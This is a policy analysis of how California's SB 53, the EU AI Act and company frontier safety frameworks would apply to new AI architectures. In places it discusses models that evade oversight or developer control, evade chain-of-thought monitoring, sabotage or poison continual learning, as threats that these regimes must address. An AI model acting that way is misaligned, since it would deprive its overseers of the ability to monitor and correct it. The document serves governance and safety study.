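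The EU does better here because of its lower threshold. A chatbot trained with 10^24 operations is probably a general-purpose model, so its provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. But the provider doesn't have to assess the model's safety unless the Commission designates the model, and providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty too. Designation may also be hard to justify, because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model trained with little compute could be very good at attacking power grids but far behind the most advanced models at everything else.

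### A model that learns its way across the threshold

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^11 weights on 2 × 10^13 tokens, then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. After release, the model keeps learning from its users' work, and this further training takes 10^23 operations a day.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
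|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 100 days of learning in use | 10^25 | 10^26 | Yes | Exactly at the threshold |

Under EU law, the company must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks before release, because the model passes 10^25 operations a sixth of the way through its initial training. The company can calculate this in advance, and its EU duties don't change on day 100.

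In California the model goes on sale as an ordinary foundation model, without a transparency report. Just after day 100 it becomes a frontier model, and some duties apply immediately. The company must report critical safety incidents and, if its revenue was above $500 million, must have a published safety framework that covers this model. SB 53 gives no grace period for writing one.

The transparency report is the difficult part. A developer must publish it before or while "deploying" a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party. On day 100 the company releases nothing, since customers have already been using the model for more than three months, so it could argue that it never had to publish a report. The Attorney General could reply that the company makes an updated model available every day, so the first version above the threshold is a newly deployed frontier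 model. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the text doesn't settle the question, and even under that reading the public would get the risk assessment 100 days late.

The company's plans also matter. A frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that meant to let its model learn for a year was arguably a frontier developer from the start, but one that meant to review the experiment after a month, and then let it continue, was not. Two companies with identical models could therefore come under the law at different times, depending on their plans.

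Copies that learn separately create a larger problem. Suppose the learning takes place in 1,000 hospitals, each using 10^20 operations a day. If the company merges what the copies learn into one model every night, that model reaches the threshold in 100 days. If each hospital keeps its own version, each version takes 100,000 days, or about 274 years, even though the total compute is the same. The separate versions could be harder to oversee, because an evaluator who tested one would learn little about the others, yet the law would not cover them for centuries.

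It is also unclear whether this training counts as the developer's or the hospital's. SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer applies", which may not include changes that a model makes to itself on a hospital's computers. CSIS notes that SB 53 and RAISE place duties only on developers, so the hospital has none. In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. One hospital in this example would take 300,000 days to use that much.

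According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the European Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large training run until it is no longer used, unless another company significantly modifies it. This keeps the original provider responsible while the model changes. But a recital of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its binding articles, describes the relevant compute as that used to improve a model before deployment. A model released after 9 × 10^24 operations of training that passed 10^25 by continuing to learn after release might therefore never trigger the presumption of systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model.

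### Systems that don't use language

The general agent that learns to run one chemical plant and then another is an "artificial intelligence model" under SB 53, but it may not be a foundation model. If it learned by trial and error in a simulator, its developer could argue that it wasn't trained on "a broad data set" because it generated its own experience. It outputs only control settings, so it is hard to call it "designed for generality of output". It clearly meets only the third condition, adaptability, and the law requires all three. A court might read the first two generously, because SB 53 provides for liberal construction to serve its purposes. The developer would still have a respectable argument for publishing nothing, even if training took 10^27 operations.

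In the EU, the binding definition fits this agent well if the agent can do a wide range of tasks. The agent does not meet the Commission's criterion, however, because it generates no language, images or video. The guidelines include a model of physical systems, trained with 10^24 operations, as an example that is out of scope. The Commission's first reason is that the model generates none of these outputs, and it cites the model's narrow range of tasks only as confirmation. A developer that read only the criterion would conclude that it had no duties. But the guidelines also contain exceptions, so the developer would have to decide whether its agent showed significant generality, and there is no test for that.

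The EU's language-specific assumption is in the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and the Commission says its approach may change with the technology. It could add another kind of output without amending the Act, whereas California would need a new statute to change the definition of a foundation model.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

None of the definitions depends on whether people can read a model's intermediate steps, so a language model that reasons in lists of numbers stays covered. Its training operations may be harder to count, because the formula 6 × N × D assumes that each token passes through the network once. If the model in the worked example sent every token through the same weights four times during initial training, it would use about 2.4 × 10^26 operations instead of 6 × 10^25. An outsider who knew only its size and its training data would wrongly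 place it below the American threshold.

The law counts operations, however, and a developer can estimate them from its hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved

This works for any architecture that runs on countable chips, and the Commission's guidelines accept estimates based on either hardware or architecture. But current regulation relies on companies to report their own compute, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises, and small accounting choices can decide whether a model is covered. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model makes many attempts at a task before the algorithm adjusts any weights. If the company in the worked example had left out 2 × 10^25 operations spent on those attempts, its true total at release would have been 1.1 × 10^26, and California's law would have applied from the first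 day.

### Two companies with a different approach

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, illustrates how the American tests apply to a laboratory without customers. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, but it had no product on sale and had not published figures for its training compute. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, Sutskever described a future system that would keep learning on the job after release.

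Money from investors is not revenue, and SB 53 adds an investor's revenue to a company's own only if the investor controls the company or both are under common control. Without sales of its own, Safe Superintelligence would fall far short of $500 million in revenue. It could still be a frontier developer, because a company with $3 billion can afford 10^26 operations. They cost about $140 million if a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second runs at 40% of full speed and rents for $2 an hour.

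If the company did begin such a run, it would have to report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It would have to publish a transparency report only if it gave outsiders access to the model for some purpose other than development or testing. It would not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of risks from internal use, although the danger from a laboratory that releases nothing comes almost entirely from what it does internally. If the company stayed below 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require nothing of it.

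European law might reach further. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the AI Act can apply to a model its developer never releases. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A laboratory that only does research would probably not be covered, because the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

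AMI Labs, a Paris company that Yann LeCun started after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, is building world models. It raised about $1 billion in early 2026 and has named industrial process control as one possible use. The company is new and unlikely to meet California's revenue test soon. The EU has no such test, so AMI's duties there will depend on what its models can do and what they output. A world model that generated no language and served one industry would be out of scope. If it could handle many industries, its coverage would depend on the undefined phrase "significant generality".

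The revenue test doesn't depend on any architecture, so it will keep covering large companies whatever they build. But a new architecture may well come from a new company, which the test could miss because such a company can spend heavily for years before it sells anything.

### Updating the definitions

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider federal law, international standards, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

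The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass as a bill. California statutes normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a change proposed at the start of 2027 would usually apply from 2028 at the earliest. More seriously, "foundation model" is not on the list, so the department could propose a lower compute threshold for the next review cycle and leave in place the conditions that exclude the chemical-plant agent. Its criteria also favour compute, which a company can estimate in advance, over tests of what a finished model can do.

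The department must consider recent evidence and developments relevant to the whole act, so it can still point out a problem with the underlying definition. The requirement for outside verification might even count against compute as a measure, since the figures come from the company itself. The Carnegie guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues counts coverage among the early choices that will shape California's policy for years. It also calls on the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Much of that research would happen inside a company before any release, which is a reason to look again at laboratories without revenue.

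According to Mondaq, a recent executive order by President Trump creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models and leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency. The director could change that figure faster than a legislature could, but companies would find it harder to plan ahead, and the public might find it harder to see why it had changed.

The EU lies between these arrangements. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. A formula tied to the growth of the largest training runs would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would also exclude more of the capable models that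 need little training compute. The power to designate individual models is therefore more useful if architectures change than the power to move the threshold.

Designation works only if the Commission knows about the model. Providers notify it when they reach 10^25 operations, so it may not learn of a dangerous model trained with less. To address this, the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a formal alert. The panel can follow published research and models that anyone can download, but it is much less likely to notice an unfamiliar system that a company is quietly leasing to a few industrial customers.

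### Measuring capability

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing. It would then cover a model that can attack a power grid, no matter who built it or how little compute they used. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a shared minimum standard for cyber risk that depends on both the model's ability and the conditions of its release. Outside evaluators could measure this ability on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

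The release conditions are harder to verify. An auditor would need to know how well the company checks its customers' identities, how often users evade its monitoring and how securely it stores the model's weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that outsiders can partly verify the standard now, but that no existing body can enforce it across companies. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company whose framework set a lower standard could miss this one without breaking that framework.

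Somebody also has to run a capability test before anyone knows whether the law applies. Requiring every small developer to run one would be expensive, and testing only the likely cases would still require a cheap first filter such as compute. A regulator could set that filter at a low compute threshold, say 10^24 operations, and require the full set of safety documents only from developers whose models had concerning results. Many more companies would have to run a test, but few would have to do anything else.

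Capability tests also go out of date. A cyber range can test any system that can operate a computer, even if its reasoning isn't readable. But it wouldn't show whether a plant controller could help make a nerve agent, and a model that learns after release could pass a test and become dangerous within months. The regulator would have to write new tests for new kinds of system and repeat the old ones, which it wouldn't have to do if it counted operations instead.

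### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under entity-based regulation, the law covers a company based on features such as its total spending on AI research and development. The company's duties extend to its work as a whole, including models it hasn't released. Nobody has to decide whether a new system is a foundation model or when it passed 10^26 operations.

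Michigan's House Bill 4668 comes close to this. According to the Reason Foundation, it has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Safe Superintelligence could meet such a test without any customers, depending on how fast it is spending its $3 billion. SB 53's revenue test also applies to the company, but it can only reduce the duties of a developer that the compute threshold already covers.

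The main objection is that a small company with a cheap, dangerous model would not be covered. A partial reply is that a cheap training run can follow expensive research. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of the official training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A company that invents an architecture will usually have paid for many failed attempts, which a test of total spending would count. The reply is much weaker for a company that copies a published method or distils a rival's model, since others paid for the failed attempts.

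Companies could also dispute what counts as spending on AI, or divide it among subsidiaries. Legislators can address the use of subsidiaries by combining the spending of affiliated companies, as SB 53 already does with revenue. AI research is harder to define. A broad definition would cover a bank that spends $100 million a year on fraud detection and has no model that could cause a catastrophe. Michigan's second condition, $5 million on one model, would not necessarily exclude the bank. Requiring that the company be developing general-purpose systems would exclude it, but officials would then have to define generality, the same problem that the chemical-plant agent raised. They would at least be considering the company's whole research programme, and a company that tells investors its agent can run any factory would find it hard to argue to a regulator that the same agent is narrow.

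## What a safety framework must say, and how much of it depends on current models

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. The list of subjects, as AGORA reproduces it, refers to very little technology. The only component of a neural network it names is the model's weights, and it doesn't mention text, prompts or any training method. The ten commitments in the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter cover most of the same subjects in more detail.

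Six of the subjects California requires a framework to cover are organisational, concerning who decides, when, and with whose help. The other four call for technical judgements about the model.

| Subject in SB 53 | Kind of duty | Closest match in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Organisational | Keeping the framework at the state of the art (Commitment 1) |
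| Reviewing assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Organisational | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4) |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Organisational | Independent external evaluators (Commitment 3) |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report | Organisational | Yearly assessment of the framework (Commitment 1) |
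| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Organisational | Serious-incident reporting (Commitment 9) |
| Internal governance that ensures the company carries out the framework | Organisational | Allocating responsibility for risk (Commitment 8) |
| Setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing models against them | Technical | Model evaluations and risk tiers (Commitments 3 and 4) |
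| Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Technical | Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) |
| Securing unreleased model weights | Technical | Security mitigations (Commitment 6) |
| Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model getting around oversight | Technical | No separate commitment, though risk assessment covers the model's whole life |

Most of the organisational duties would survive any of the four changes, because a company can name the executive who approves a release, or hire outside assessors, before it knows what kind of system it will release. The duty to explain when a modified model needs a new report depends more on the technology, since an assistant that changes its own weights every night is always being modified.

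SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a company could arguably cover third-party assessment by explaining that it seldom uses any. But the company must comply with the framework it publishes, so how strictly it is bound depends on how firmly it words the document. The EU Code gives companies less discretion. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, describe the mitigations for each tier, and estimate when they will reach the next one.

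The Code also comes closer to describing a language model. Its examples of safety mitigations include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests and making its chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning) more transparent. These are only examples, so a company with a different kind of system could substitute others.

The list of harms contains a less obvious assumption. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control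 of its developer or user.

Suppose the agent that runs a chemical plant misjudges a pressure reading and causes an explosion that kills 60 people. SB 53 would probably not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the agent hasn't helped anyone build a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control, and its mistake would not be murder. The developer's framework would then not have to address the risk, even if the law clearly covered the agent. The EU Code names CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but also requires companies to look for other systemic risks. California's ten subjects include no such open-ended search, which would be one of the most useful duties to have after an architecture change.

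### From threshold to safeguard in three companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one framework for legal compliance and another that is voluntary. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what best practice should be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary that the EU Code calls for. OpenAI (2026) still describes its voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, although it was rewriting that document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and that was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level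 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

All three companies connect a capability threshold to an evaluation, and the evaluation to a safeguard. How much of this assumes a language model depends on the danger.

OpenAI's rules on hacking depend the least on current models. The highest of its three tiers for cyber offence covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a goal. OpenAI uses nearly the same words for the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. To decide whether a model has reached a tier, the company first runs tests that it can easily repeat, having set in advance which scores would cause concern. It then considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts and slower tests by outside evaluators. If the remaining risk is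 unacceptable, OpenAI must add safeguards before it deploys the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on known flaws, and found two previously unknown flaws in an internal test. OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks and limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users.

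Very little of this depends on language. Hacking tests work on any system that can operate a computer, and vetting customers works for any online service.

Google's rules on weapons depend much more on language. A model reaches Google's threshold for CBRN risk if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google tests for this with "early warning evaluations" based on specific threat scenarios. Testers give the model extra compute while it runs, along with scaffolding, which is software that supplies it with tools and lets it work in steps. An alert threshold slightly below the main one gives Google time to prepare a response.

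If a model reaches the main threshold, Google develops safeguards such as safety post-training, jailbreak detection and checks on users' identities. Google gives a high refusal rate, together with resistance to jailbreaks, as an example of evidence that these safeguards work. Staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must agree before public release. To protect the weights, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which builds on a level defined by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

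The refusal rate is useful only if people misuse a model by asking it for something, and jailbreak detection is useful only if attackers word their requests cleverly. The threshold itself would still make sense for another kind of system. Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares its CBRN Tier 2 models with the tools available in 2021. Because both baselines are in the past, the thresholds don't become more lenient as ordinary AI tools improve.

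Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, again with tiers of capability. An example of its approach comes from an earlier edition of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. As a precaution, it applied the safeguards the policy required above that threshold.

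Two of those safeguards depend heavily on the form of the model. Anthropic trained classifiers, which are separate models that scan a user's input and the answer for dangerous content and can block it. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that the weights of a large model would take a long time to copy. If each weight occupies one byte, a model with a trillion weights is a terabyte of data, and a thief limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to copy it, which could give staff time to notice and stop the theft.

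### Applying the four test cases

If models needed less training compute, the thresholds and most evaluations would stand, because they are based on what a model can do, not on how much compute was used to train it. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, which is sensible when users can get more out of a model by letting it run longer.

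The documents' coverage is more fragile. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies only to frontier models as SB 53 defines them and to models with systemic risk under European law. Its Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold. A model trained with 10^24 operations and able to attack a power grid would come under this voluntary policy but might not come under the legal one. According to Rijo, Google has no compute threshold but defines frontier models as those whose general abilities approach or exceed those of its other models. A model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else could fall outside this definition, although Google says it may check such models too.

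A limit on outgoing data would need rewriting, because models that are cheaper to train are often smaller. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a model with 10 billion weights in about 17 minutes. A rival can also distil a model's abilities from its answers without access to the weights.

Google checks whether a model has gained meaningful new abilities when a round of post-training finishes. A model that keeps learning after release would never finish a round, so Google would have to time the check by date or by a measured amount of change instead. Google also counts all versions that came from the same original training run as one model. Two copies of an assistant that had diverged over six months at different hospitals would therefore still count as the same model.

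Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It makes the same decision whenever it has reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. The rule still applies to a model that learns every night, but about 180 versions could pass between scheduled decisions.

The sentences about guarding weights have a deeper problem, which begins in the statute. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. OpenAI's measures, which include encryption, access approval by several people, and detailed logs, suit a finished file in a few data centres. If a thousand hospitals hold copies that keep changing, most of the weights that matter have already left the company. "Unauthorised modification" is also hard to define when every doctor who uses the assistant modifies it. An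 attacker could change its behaviour by feeding it false cases, without breaking into anything. Checking training data for signs of tampering, which Google lists for Security Level 2+, would have to be done daily.

The chemical-plant agent is not built on language, so Google's sentence about refusal rates is meaningless for it. The classifiers need rewriting, and could check valve settings instead of sentences, for example by running each proposed setting through a simulator before the plant carries it out. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour as they interact with it, so it does not clearly apply to a valve controller.

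OpenAI's tiers for CBRN weapons depend on current models to different degrees. Tier 2 covers a model that gives meaningful help to novices, and OpenAI's example is the kind of detailed information a subject expert would give in person. An evaluator would struggle to apply that example to an agent that can't talk. One way for a model to reach Tier 3 is to complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to equipment. This wording would easily cover an agent that operated laboratory equipment. Such an agent could reach Tier 3, the highest tier, without ever having shown the abilities in the Tier 2 examples, so a company that relied on Tier 2 for early warning might not get any.

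Google's rule for accepting risk could also fail here. Google deems a model safe enough for further development and release if it has reached none of the company's capability levels. These levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that evade oversight, so an agent whose main danger was an industrial accident would pass. Google says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk, but its rule for accepting a model doesn't depend on the results.

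OpenAI's second tier for loss of control includes the ability to evade monitoring of the model's chain of thought. A model that reasons in lists of numbers, which humans cannot read, has no written reasoning to disguise. The criterion would then apply either to no models of this kind or to all of them, including harmless ones, and in both cases it would fail to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

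Google describes a similar danger in more general terms. Its level for stealth and situational awareness concerns a model that can find out about its own deployment and get around "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. That description would still apply after a change of architecture, because it doesn't specify a mechanism. Google mentions chain-of-thought monitoring only as an example of an additional safeguard, and could replace it with another.

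OpenAI may soon have to decide how its framework's wording applies to Astra. Rediff describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that moves part of a model's reasoning into internal calculations with no readable output. OpenAI's chief scientist defended the design and said the company was trying to preserve its ability to monitor the chain of thought. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which leaves it room to change them.

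Other safeguards do not need readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and training the company's frontier models without live internet access. Both measures would work for a system that reasoned in numbers or controlled valves. But a ban on live internet access during training would be hard to apply to a model that learns from its customers, because using that model also trains it.

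One of Google's thresholds would still apply after any change of architecture. It concerns a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than it was historically. Google can assess this partly from records of its own progress, whether a chatbot or something quite different caused the acceleration. However, the records can show an acceleration only after it has begun.

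### How much the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, has compared the frameworks in the most detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and suggested an improvement. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

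Comparing AI companies with nuclear operators may seem harsh, and the assessors accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
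| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The largest gap is in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still unfinished. Companies therefore can't blame immature science for weak governance provisions. These organisational duties are also the part of a framework that a change of architecture would damage least.

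Almost all companies were weak in three technical areas. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. Failing to look for unidentified risks is especially serious for a new architecture, because its most important dangers may not be on any existing list.

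The scores are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they reflect whether a commitment is present, not its quality. The benchmark comes from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, had published with colleagues earlier in 2025, so the scores partly measure how far companies agreed with SaferAI's own views. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and version 3.1 of Google's framework came out after the assessment. A new round might score them higher, particularly on governance, since Google has added a description of its internal structure, though it is a single paragraph and doesn't name the people who make decisions.

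METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed this kind of policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what twelve companies' policies have in common, without scoring them. The shared elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, the timing of evaluations, accountability and plans for updates. SB 53's ten subjects follow much the same outline, but METR's list also includes the conditions under which a company would halt deployment or development. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risk before a release, but not to say what result would stop the release.

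Companies largely agree on what headings a safety framework should have, but Stelling and colleagues find that companies often promise little under those headings.

Even a precise threshold is useful only if there is a good test for it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh identified six measurement challenges for safety frameworks in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), and proposed ways to make the measurements more valid and reliable. A valid test measures the danger the threshold describes, and a reliable one gives a similar result when repeated. OpenAI acknowledges part of the difficulty by calling its routine evaluations "proxies". Some of them can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is above it.

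Evaluators learn from experience how good a proxy is. If models that answer hard questions about virology also turn out to help novices in a laboratory, evaluators can use the questions as an easy and useful warning test. That evidence comes from language models, and there would be none like it for the chemical-plant agent, so a developer could report precise scores on a new test without knowing what they implied about the danger. The framework's sentence about using "state-of-the-art evaluations" would still apply, but for some years such evaluations might barely exist.

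### Whether general wording is a strength

Companies have a good argument for writing in general terms. Anthropic wants transparency law to avoid locking in specific technical methods "that may not make sense over time", and to let standards adapt as practice improves. Google says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. Comparing Google's sentence about oversight with OpenAI's sentence about the chain of thought supports this argument, because Google's is more general and would still apply if the architecture changed.

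But a sentence can also last because it commits no one to anything. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and often promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" advice from external experts, which would be true even if it never did. Google's framework calls for the company either to secure a dangerous model's weights at the recommended level or to assess "otherwise" that the existing level is adequate, a rule that seems hard to break.

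The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the April 2025 version described safeguards but generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. The post concludes that this "isn't much of a commitment". METR (2025) published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code, with placeholders for the company to fill in. METR does not present it as ideal, but it shows how much of a framework someone can write without knowing anything about the company's models.

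Some companies compare their models' risks with those of competitors' models. Google, for instance, considers whether a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, because its own release would then add less danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry. The comparisons would also be of little use to the first company with a new architecture, because no similar model would exist.

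The choice between lasting and committing is less stark than it first appears, because a sentence can be general about technology and strict about decisions. Consider three rules that a developer might write about weapons:

- "We train our models to refuse 99% of dangerous questions." An outsider could check this, but only for a chatbot.
- "We apply appropriate safeguards." This applies to every system, and a company could hardly break it.
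- "We will not release a system until two outside teams, each with 30 days and full access, have tried and failed to use it to produce a listed chemical agent's harmless substitute." This fits a chatbot or a plant controller, and an outsider could tell whether the company had kept to it.

The third rule has drawbacks. Outside teams with no experience of a new architecture might fail because they don't know how to use it, so the company would need to show that the teams were competent. It would also have to repeat the exercise for a model that learns after release. And it would be committing itself before it knew what its next system would look like. SB 53 discourages such commitments, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for writing a vague one. The EU Code encourages more specific commitments by requiring measurable tiers.

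Another candidate, drawn from existing practice, is a firm rule that a company must add safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both strengthened their precautions for this reason. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Google's assessment of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, also could not rule out various thresholds. Such a rule would become more protective after an architecture change, because a company that understood its system less could rule out less. The added protection would have some commercial cost, since harmless systems would also face delays.

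None of this helps if the developer hasn't committed to following the rule. OpenAI's framework records that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution", but it does not commit the company to doing so again.

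## What must be reported about each model, and what the reports can show

The laws require documents about each model as well as a safety framework. These documents contain most of the evidence an outsider could use to judge whether the company followed its framework. California requires a transparency report. The EU Code has a Model Documentation Form, which covers how the company built the model and what it is for, and a Model Report, which covers the model's risks.

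### The fields of the three documents

| | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Documentation Form | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main readers** | The public | Companies that build on the model; AI Office and national authorities on request | AI Office |
| **Identity** | Developer's website; a way to contact it; release date | Provider and model names; versions; proof of authenticity; release dates; any earlier model it is based on | Versions on sale or in use, and how their risks differ |
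| **Design** | Languages; types of output | Architecture; design choices; types and maximum size of input and output; number of weights | Architecture, abilities and tendencies, and how they differ from the company's other models |
| **Use** | Intended uses; general restrictions | Intended or prohibited uses; distribution; licence; suitable products; hardware and software needed | Past and expected uses; principles the model should follow; topics it should refuse; its standing instructions |
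| **Training** | None | Method and reasons for it; source, amount, selection and cleaning of data; time, compute and energy | Method and data in outline |
| **Risk** | From large developers only: summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework | Checks for unsuitable or biased data | Risk estimates; test results and samples; safeguards and their limits; outside reports; reasons for accepting the risk |
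| **Change** | None | Date and version number of the form | Conditions that would undermine those reasons; plans for the next six months; wider changes in risk |

The California column follows the statute as AGORA reproduces it. A company that redacts its report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not list architecture, training data or training compute among the items a report must include.

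The *Model Documentation Form* covers architecture, training data and compute, but not every reader sees all three. The recommended length for the architecture description is 20 words. A company that builds a product on the model learns its general architecture and where the training data came from, but not how much compute the training used. National authorities see compute to the nearest power of ten, and only the AI Office can obtain a figure with two significant digits.

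The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the EU Code, states that companies that build on the model receive their share of this information without asking. The AI Office must request it, state the legal basis for the request, and ask only for what it strictly needs. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the form but does not require it.

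The Model Report goes to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, and the public gets at most a summary. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the source for the contents in the table. Two of its requirements are especially useful for an unfamiliar system. A company must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge the model's behaviour as well as its score. It must also report changes that affect risk more widely, and the Code's examples include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or ability, and written reasoning that has become harder for humans to read.

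### Confidential reports on internal use

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. SB 53 covers this use by requiring large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. One such risk is that a model writing the company's software could get around the staff and systems that supervise it.

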